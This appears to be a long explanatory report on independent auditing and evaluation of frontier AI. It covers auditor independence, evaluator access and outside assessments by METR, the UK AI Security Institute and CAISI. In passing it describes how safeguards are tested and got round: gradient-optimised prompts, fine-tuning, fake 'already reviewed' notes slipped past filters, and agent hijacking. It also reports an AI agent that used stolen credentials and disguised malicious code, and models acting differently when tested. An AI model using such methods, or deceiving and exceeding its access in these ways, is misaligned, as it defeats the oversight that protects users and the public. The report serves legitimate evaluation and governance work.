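The biggest difference is that a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and see whether the first team lied, while no equipment can measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about that chance. Back-checks would work best for the parts of an AI audit that another team can repeat, such as counting refusals, rerunning tests or checking whether staff really banned suspicious users.

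Another problem is that AI has only a few frontier developers and few people who can audit them, whereas the study had 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. An auditor picked at random might not know enough about the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for longer than a year where it takes time to learn about a client.

AI companies would also have less reason to respond to an honest report if nobody could punish them, whereas the Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Finally, the experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

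Gujarat's old audit system may be as instructive as the new one. It already had certificates, a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client, and a penalty for lying. Many proposals for AI auditing rely on similar safeguards, but in Gujarat they failed while plants chose their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the results.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

The most direct remedy is to have someone else pay. Brundage and colleagues list options including a levy on the whole industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in risky settings. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

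Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from one that kills a million people. A levy avoids this problem, but whoever runs the fund has to pay enough for proper work. Otherwise, auditors could have the same reason to skip measurements that low fees gave auditors in Gujarat.

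Pooling the fees does little if the company can still choose a friendly auditor, so a regulator should assign the auditor. It could choose at random from qualified auditors and keep each one in place for several years. The company would need a way to object, for instance if the auditor had worked for a competitor, but not a right to keep refusing until it got the auditor it wanted.

If companies continue to pay auditors directly, limiting how much an auditor earns from any one client can help. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures would work for frontier AI, and arithmetic supports them. An auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. A firm with plenty of other business could meet the limit more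 easily, which would favour the big accounting firms over specialists.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than removing them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose theirs, including financial dependence. A public register could also list auditors' shareholdings and other ties. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the auditor still has the same reason to please the client.

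A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. Without one, an auditor might be lenient with a company that could soon offer them a well-paid job. But the field has so few experts that a two-year wait could stop many of the people who understand the newest models from working as auditors.

Accreditation sets a minimum standard for who may do audits, and auditors who do poor work can lose it, but only if somebody checks that work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the work of auditors of publicly listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and other scandals, as a private non-profit body with legal powers to set standards, inspect auditors and punish them.

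Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and could fine them or withdraw their credentials. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which would be the closest AI equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks.

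An oversight board has limits on its own. The 2002 law let American companies keep paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In the earlier example, the board makes exposure more likely but leaves the $1.5 million at stake. Pooling fees and assigning auditors removes the temptation, so combining these changes with a board should work better than either approach alone.

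### Competing licensed verifiers

A different approach is to create a market of auditors that the government regulates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that governments can't write technical rules quickly enough to keep up with AI, but that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much risk the public must accept.

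Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would decide what result it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would invent their own tests and tools, and companies could switch regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw money and talent into oversight technology, much as it has into AI.

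For biological weapons, the government would set a date by which developers of frontier models had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license only companies whose work justified high confidence that a model could not significantly help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as "high confidence" and keep re-examining the licensed companies, making the requirements more specific as they learned.

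In recent proposals, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. California set standards for IVOs in September 2026, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license them nationally. IVOs generally have a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could also impose requirements and collect fines.

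### Does competition reward rigour?

Supporters think IVOs would compete to do good work. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that each would build a track record, and that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could also lose its licence.

In this argument, only the threat of losing the licence gives verifiers a direct reason to be rigorous. A developer in a hurry might well prefer a verifier that is fast, competent, cheap and lenient. Some developers would pay for a strict one to impress customers or insurers, but those customers and insurers would first have to know which verifiers were strict. In Gujarat, competition helped push the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

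Hadfield and Clark anticipate part of this objection. In their plan, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that fail to achieve the government's goals should lose their licences. This works if the government can measure the results, as it can with self-driving cars by counting accidents and checking whether one regulator's clients have too many. The same method is unacceptable for biological attacks, because several would have to happen before the government could tell which verifier was careless.

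Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how the government should reward private regulators. In their model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be. Good testing costs more, so regulators don't invest in it without the right incentives. Paying every regulator the same amount doesn't help if the government can't tell which ones test well.

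Paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. Suppose good testing costs an extra $1 million and the reward is $2 million. If companies see that a regulator is thorough and behave safely, the regulator catches nobody, earns no reward and loses $1 million. A careless regulator also catches nobody, but it avoids the extra cost. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies realize that they can take risks.

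Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With the same numbers, a thorough regulator makes $1 million when its clients behave safely. A careless regulator with unsafe clients makes nothing if the government always discovers its mistakes, but if the government discovers them only half the time, it makes $1 million on average, as much as the thorough one.

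The model is simple, and it leaves out the main worry about IVOs, that companies could shop around, because it matches companies with regulators. It still shows why a market for verifiers needs a government that can check their work. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of what can happen without that. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that Boeing had made more powerful during development. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but the agency licensing them could lose its understanding of the technology in the same way.

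### The licence rules that matter most

How rigorous IVOs become will depend largely on a few rules in their licences, including those on how easily a client can switch to another IVO. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be fairly easy, because otherwise there is little competition. But a company that can leave at any time can also threaten to leave over a bad finding. A reasonable compromise would be to allow switching only at fixed intervals, never during an assessment, and to give the old IVO's findings to the new one.

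Under the FRONTIER Act, according to King, the IVO would send its assessment to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer couldn't then hide a bad report from the government and hire another verifier, though it could still favour verifiers who rarely write bad reports.

The licensing agency has to look for verifiers' mistakes before they cause a disaster. It could have another team repeat a random sample of each verifier's work and suspend verifiers that missed serious problems. Without such checks, the threat to withdraw a licence means little, and a certificate could make matters worse by giving a careless company something to show a court or a worried customer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

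Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit each private regulator's share of the market so that several can survive. This could work for banks or employers, but frontier AI may have too few clients. With five developers and five private regulators, each regulator would have one client on average and depend on it completely. With only two regulators, the government might be afraid to close either of them.

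If developers choose and pay their own IVOs, the objection that they will shop for lenient ones is stronger than the case for competition. Competition could still be useful if a regulator paid the IVOs from a common fund and gave the most work to those whose findings held up best when checked again. IVOs would then compete to be accurate rather than to please the companies they assess.

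## Giving evaluators enough access to test a claim

Even an independent evaluator can test only what the company lets them see. How much access they need depends on the claim. For example, a company might claim that fewer than one in a thousand attempts to get its model's help with a cyberattack succeed. Testing this might require only an ordinary customer account, or it might require access to the model's internals and the company's logs, and permission to work in its office.

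*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one part can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, some backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, even for someone who has seen all its training data.

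### What each type of access permits

With black-box access, evaluators can run sets of questions, try known jailbreaks and count how often the model helps. Companies often also give evaluators access that customers don't get, such as the model's raw written reasoning or a way to switch off the filters. METR, for example, received the raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report*. This extra access can help evaluators tell whether a model doesn't know the answer or is refusing to give it.

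Grey-box access can include the probabilities behind the model's answers. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, then choosing one. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a forbidden request with "Sure". A black-box tester would probably need thousands of attempts to see that once, but a tester who can read the probabilities can find that chance with a single prompt. The model might still refuse later in the reply, so the tester would also have to check how the reply continues. Grey-box evaluators may also see how each filter responded, so they can tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request.

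Another grey-box technique is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. If a few examples are enough to make the model write working attacks, it probably already had the ability and its refusals were hiding it. This hidden ability matters if customers can fine-tune the model or if somebody steals the weights.

White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. A program can use the gradients to repeatedly adjust a prompt so that the model is less likely to refuse it. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Evaluators can also change the activations directly to find out whether the model has harmful abilities that none of their prompts brought out.

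*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to users who say they are liberal with those it gives to users who say they are conservative. A white-box auditor can also train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

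Documents, logs and interviews, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, show what people at the company did. In the cyberattack example, an evaluator could check how staff defined an "attempt", whether they dropped awkward cases and how many real customers got through. METR could not have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey by questioning the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

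Companies can also reveal much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once confirmed to METR only that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This discloses almost nothing, but the evaluator has to take the company's word for it.

Documents are of limited use without people to explain them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff can, for instance, tell auditors which records matter.

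### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that it isn't, for several reasons:

- There are far too many possible prompts to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss backdoors and other unusual failures.
- Testers see the system only as a whole, so they can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it.
- Results depend on how the testers wrote their prompts. A company that knows the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
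- Evaluators learn little about the cause of a failure. When a model explains its own answer, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

Black-box testers can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions, no finite number of prompts can guarantee that there are none. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead people to trust a system without good reason. They want auditors to disclose what access they had, and to get more access when the public needs more assurance.

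Later research partly supports them. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which attacking the models' internals revealed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. So it is still unclear how much white-box access would add for closed models, which include most of the leading ones. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson also found little data on the risks and benefits of each type of access, and warned against assuming that the benefits increase steadily as access deepens.

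*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and create less risk of leaks. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

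Evaluators' access should match the claim they are testing. If a company says its product rarely helps attackers, realistic black-box tests of that product are the most direct evidence. If it says the underlying model can't help them, evaluators need at least a version without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it. White-box access is most useful when the model might be hiding an ability. The term "black-box" also covers more than it did in 2024, when Casper and colleagues were mostly describing evaluators who could only send prompts and read answers.

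### What a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to get a model's help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the evaluator may have seen no failures by chance. Statisticians can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

If the model fails at a rate of *p*, each attempt has a 1 − *p* chance of coming out clean. The chance that *n* independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

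(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The table shows what different bounds would mean for a service that receives a million such attempts a day.

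| Attempts, all clean | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

The company in the example claimed a failure rate below one in a thousand, so an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts, none of them successful, to support the claim. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but if it were 0.1%, a thousand attempts would succeed every day, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

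Even this bound holds only if the evaluator's attempts resemble real ones. Suppose all 3,000 were plain requests in English, but 1% of real attempts use a trick the evaluator didn't know about, and it works half the time. The trick alone would make 0.5% of real attempts succeed, or 5,000 a day, five times the supposed maximum. Making another 3,000 plain requests would not reveal the problem.

The attempts also have to be independent. An evaluator might reach 3,000 by writing 100 requests and sending each one 30 times. If the model nearly always gives the same response to the same request, the evaluator learns little more than from 100 attempts, for which the bound is about 3%.

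Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This is a reason to give evaluators access to the models' written reasoning and activations, which may contain signs of this that are missing from the answers.

### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets to rivals and dangerous tools to criminals. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March a thief stole a key to its account for publicly available models and spent credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The theft went unnoticed partly because the developer had given METR the credits for free and the key couldn't be given a spending limit. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. A bug had left some sensitive model outputs exposed, though METR believes the attackers didn't see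 them.

There are four main ways to reduce such risks, and each still leaves some exposure.

**On-site review.** Evaluators work in the company's offices, often on its devices, so the weights and documents never leave. Nuclear inspectors also work on site. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

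Evaluators remember what they saw, and their next client may be a rival, which creates a security risk. The company also has to screen and supervise its visitors. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Working on site can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Krywko quotes Chiodo's warning that auditors with a desk and a badge may become friends with the people they should be criticising.

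With restricted teams, the company shares material with only a few of the evaluator's staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers.

But the information still leaves the company, so its security depends on the evaluator's systems. METR's two incidents show the value and limits of restricting access within the evaluator's team. The key stolen in March belonged to a researcher with no access to sensitive material, so the thief could use only public models. But the outputs exposed in May were in a database that was supposed to contain nothing sensitive. Restricting access also leaves fewer colleagues to spot mistakes in the evaluation.

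In a secure computing environment, evaluators can send a test to the company's servers and get the results back without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access when evaluators can run any white-box procedure they like. They also mention a proposal to let auditors develop tests on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one.

The security company Irregular describes a secure enclave as a protected area of a computer where a model can run while its weights and the user's data stay hidden from everyone outside. In principle, an enclave could keep an AI company's model secret from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions secret from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such an enclave, but Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, the tests had involved only small AI systems that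 were not in commercial use.

The main security risk of these environments is that results can reveal secrets too. An evaluator with enough word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and some combinations of internal data could let someone reconstruct the weights. The company can limit the results it returns, but that may also block legitimate tests. Charnock and colleagues still think companies could safely offer grey-box access now, using controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements.

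**Automated summaries.** An AI model reads material that is too sensitive to share and reports what it finds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic tried something similar on itself by giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it to check a draft risk report. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the model's criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Because the company used its own model to check its own report, the review isn't a substitute for an outside evaluator.

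The summarising model creates a security risk because it needs access to a great deal of secret material. Someone who broke into the system could get all of it, and an evaluator could piece a secret together by asking many narrow questions. Summaries can also be wrong. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. Readers on the LessWrong forum pointed out one resulting error when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. An AI agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, but the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Evaluators who use summaries should therefore be able to read a random sample of the originals, perhaps on site.

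### Time, computing and the right version of the model

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually too short to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the company may change the model before the evaluators finish.

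Extra time can make a big difference. OpenAI first planned for the Hugging Face investigators to spend two days on site. After they raised questions about the data and its gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. Even six days was short by METR's own standard, since METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

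Evaluators also need a large computing budget. METR estimated that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided. Brundage and colleagues expected some entire audits at the lowest assurance level to cost that much. Limits on how fast evaluators can send prompts also restrict how much they can test. At 100 prompts an hour, 3,000 attempts would take 30 hours, but three million would take more than three years. If the company supplies the computing, it should not be able to watch the tests, because it could train its next model to pass them.

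Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards. If they can test only the finished product and it fails to write an attack, they can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. They can find out by testing both versions. Suppose the model writes a working attack in 40% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 3,000 attempts with them. The safeguards are then preventing nearly all successful attacks, and the risk would be much higher if somebody found a way around them. Charnock and colleagues think the EU code probably requires companies to provide versions without safeguards. Doing so creates a security risk, since anyone who stole the evaluator's login could use a dangerous model with no safeguards.

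Evaluators sometimes can't get access to the model they most need to test. METR had called for investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But readers noted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could study the model's past behavior but couldn't test how slightly different circumstances would change it.

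Finally, somebody has to check that the model the evaluators tested is the one customers use. The evaluator can record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file containing the weights during the test and compare it with the hash of the file on the company's live servers. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The evaluator also has to compare the filters and hidden instructions, because they are not part of the weights. Someone without access to the servers can repeat a sample of the tests through an ordinary customer account, but this may miss small changes or a different model that the company gives to other customers.

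If a company refuses a request for access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, which they say established auditing standards allow. Because some requests may be unreasonable, they would let an independent body settle disputes.

### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

A reader can use these questions to judge whether the evaluators had enough access to support their conclusion:

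- **What exactly is the claim?** "The product refused our requests" needs much less access than "the model can't do this".
- **Which version did they test?** The report should name it and explain how the evaluators confirmed that customers receive the same model, filters and settings.
- **Did they test it without safeguards?** If not, they can't say much about what the model could do if the safeguards failed.
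- **What could they see and change?** Look for specifics, such as written reasoning, word probabilities, fine-tuning or activations. Labels such as "grey-box" are too vague, because people define them differently.
- **How many independent attempts did they make, and how realistic were they?** If there were no failures, divide three by the number of attempts to get the upper bound, and be suspicious of a conclusion that goes further.
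- **Did they have enough time and computing power?** The report should list the tests that the evaluators cut short or had to leave out.
- **Who chose the documents, logs and interviewees?** A sample chosen by the evaluators is better evidence than one chosen by the company.
- **Could the company see the tests in advance or watch them?** If so, good results may show only that it prepared for those questions.
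- **Did anyone check the AI's work?** If a model summarised the evidence, people should have compared some of its summaries with the originals.
- **What did the company refuse to share or remove from the report?** METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident opens with a statement that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Without a statement like this, readers can't tell whether a missing detail would have changed the result.

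## What outside assessments have found so far

An outside assessment can help in three ways. The assessors may find a fault that the company then fixes. They may show that a claim was wrong or misleading, and the company then corrects it. Or they may confirm what the company said, which gives readers more reason to believe it but changes nothing at the company. The public record has examples of all three, though much of that record comes from the companies themselves.

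### AI research at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access for the assessment of Anthropic that it published in November 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. If each model helps build a better successor, progress could become too fast for outsiders to check.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with staff. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

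Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The team said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, including about task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its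 models' capabilities, which would make the later improvement look too large.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, Anthropic would by this estimate be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The guess is quite uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

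In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research overall may speed up by less, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to remove.

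Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern about safety as well as profit, since a faster race would leave everyone less time for precautions. But the redactions affected some of the most worrying conclusions. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of such bottlenecks. Readers can examine the benchmark trend themselves, but they mostly have to trust METR on whether it will continue.

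METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress should want to see the full version.

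METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published earlier in the year, left out much less. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their non-public evidence, but the companies had no editorial control. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, they had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The difference probably comes more from the subject than from METR's methods, because a study of how a company makes progress will involve more trade secrets than a study of whether its AI agents might misbehave.

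### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) passed this assurance on to investors.

The private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

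The public statement could have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who had seen only the public version could not have discovered the understatement.

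The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

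In the first week of November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

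METR's work may have contributed to this change, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. Anthropic had its own data and had warned investors before METR published. Companies about to sell shares also have legal reasons to tell investors about important risks. But Anthropic had to see METR's text to redact it, so it may well have known the findings when it wrote that warning.

### The UK's hardest cyber test

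The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute reported that Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

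The institute then spent five months designing and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a weakness that its builders had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

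| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

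The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas security staff at a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

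Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this particular network. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%. But a different network might be much harder for it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which tests models commercially, found that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

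Between November 10 and 13, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. It published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and said they supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity. The test confirmed that the models were dangerous without safeguards, but it could not confirm OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were good enough for release.

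The results were still useful to people outside OpenAI. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The institute also learned that its hardest range was already too easy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Two models pass it every time, so it can't measure whether the next model is better, and the institute will have to build a harder range.

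### Testing by the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, often before companies release them. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Very little of this work is public. CAISI's predecessor published joint reports with the UK institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Since then CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could test without the developer's permission because anyone can download the weights.

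The total therefore shows how busy CAISI is, but not how many of its evaluations uncovered a serious problem or how many companies changed a model as a result.

In one well-documented case, OpenAI fixed security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI described in September 2025 how it had given CAISI early access to the product. CAISI studied how the system worked, then tested the released version and found two new flaws. The flaws seemed useless at first because of OpenAI's other protections, but CAISI's staff combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

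In the same period, the UK institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made some changes to its filters and rules. Anthropic reported similar help from both governments. In one attack on Anthropic's filters, testers inserted false notes that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic fixed that flaw. It also redesigned part of its safeguards after another attack exposed a weakness that a small patch wouldn't have removed.

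These accounts are specific enough to be credible, but they come from companies that benefit from showing how quickly they fix flaws and have less reason to describe the ones they chose not to fix. CAISI's early access helped it find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but customers were already using the product when OpenAI fixed them.

### Earlier reviews

In a 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI takes on its own, such as secretly undermining safety research. METR reviewed the argument that October and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. METR also thought its methods would not hold up if a company tried to game the review.

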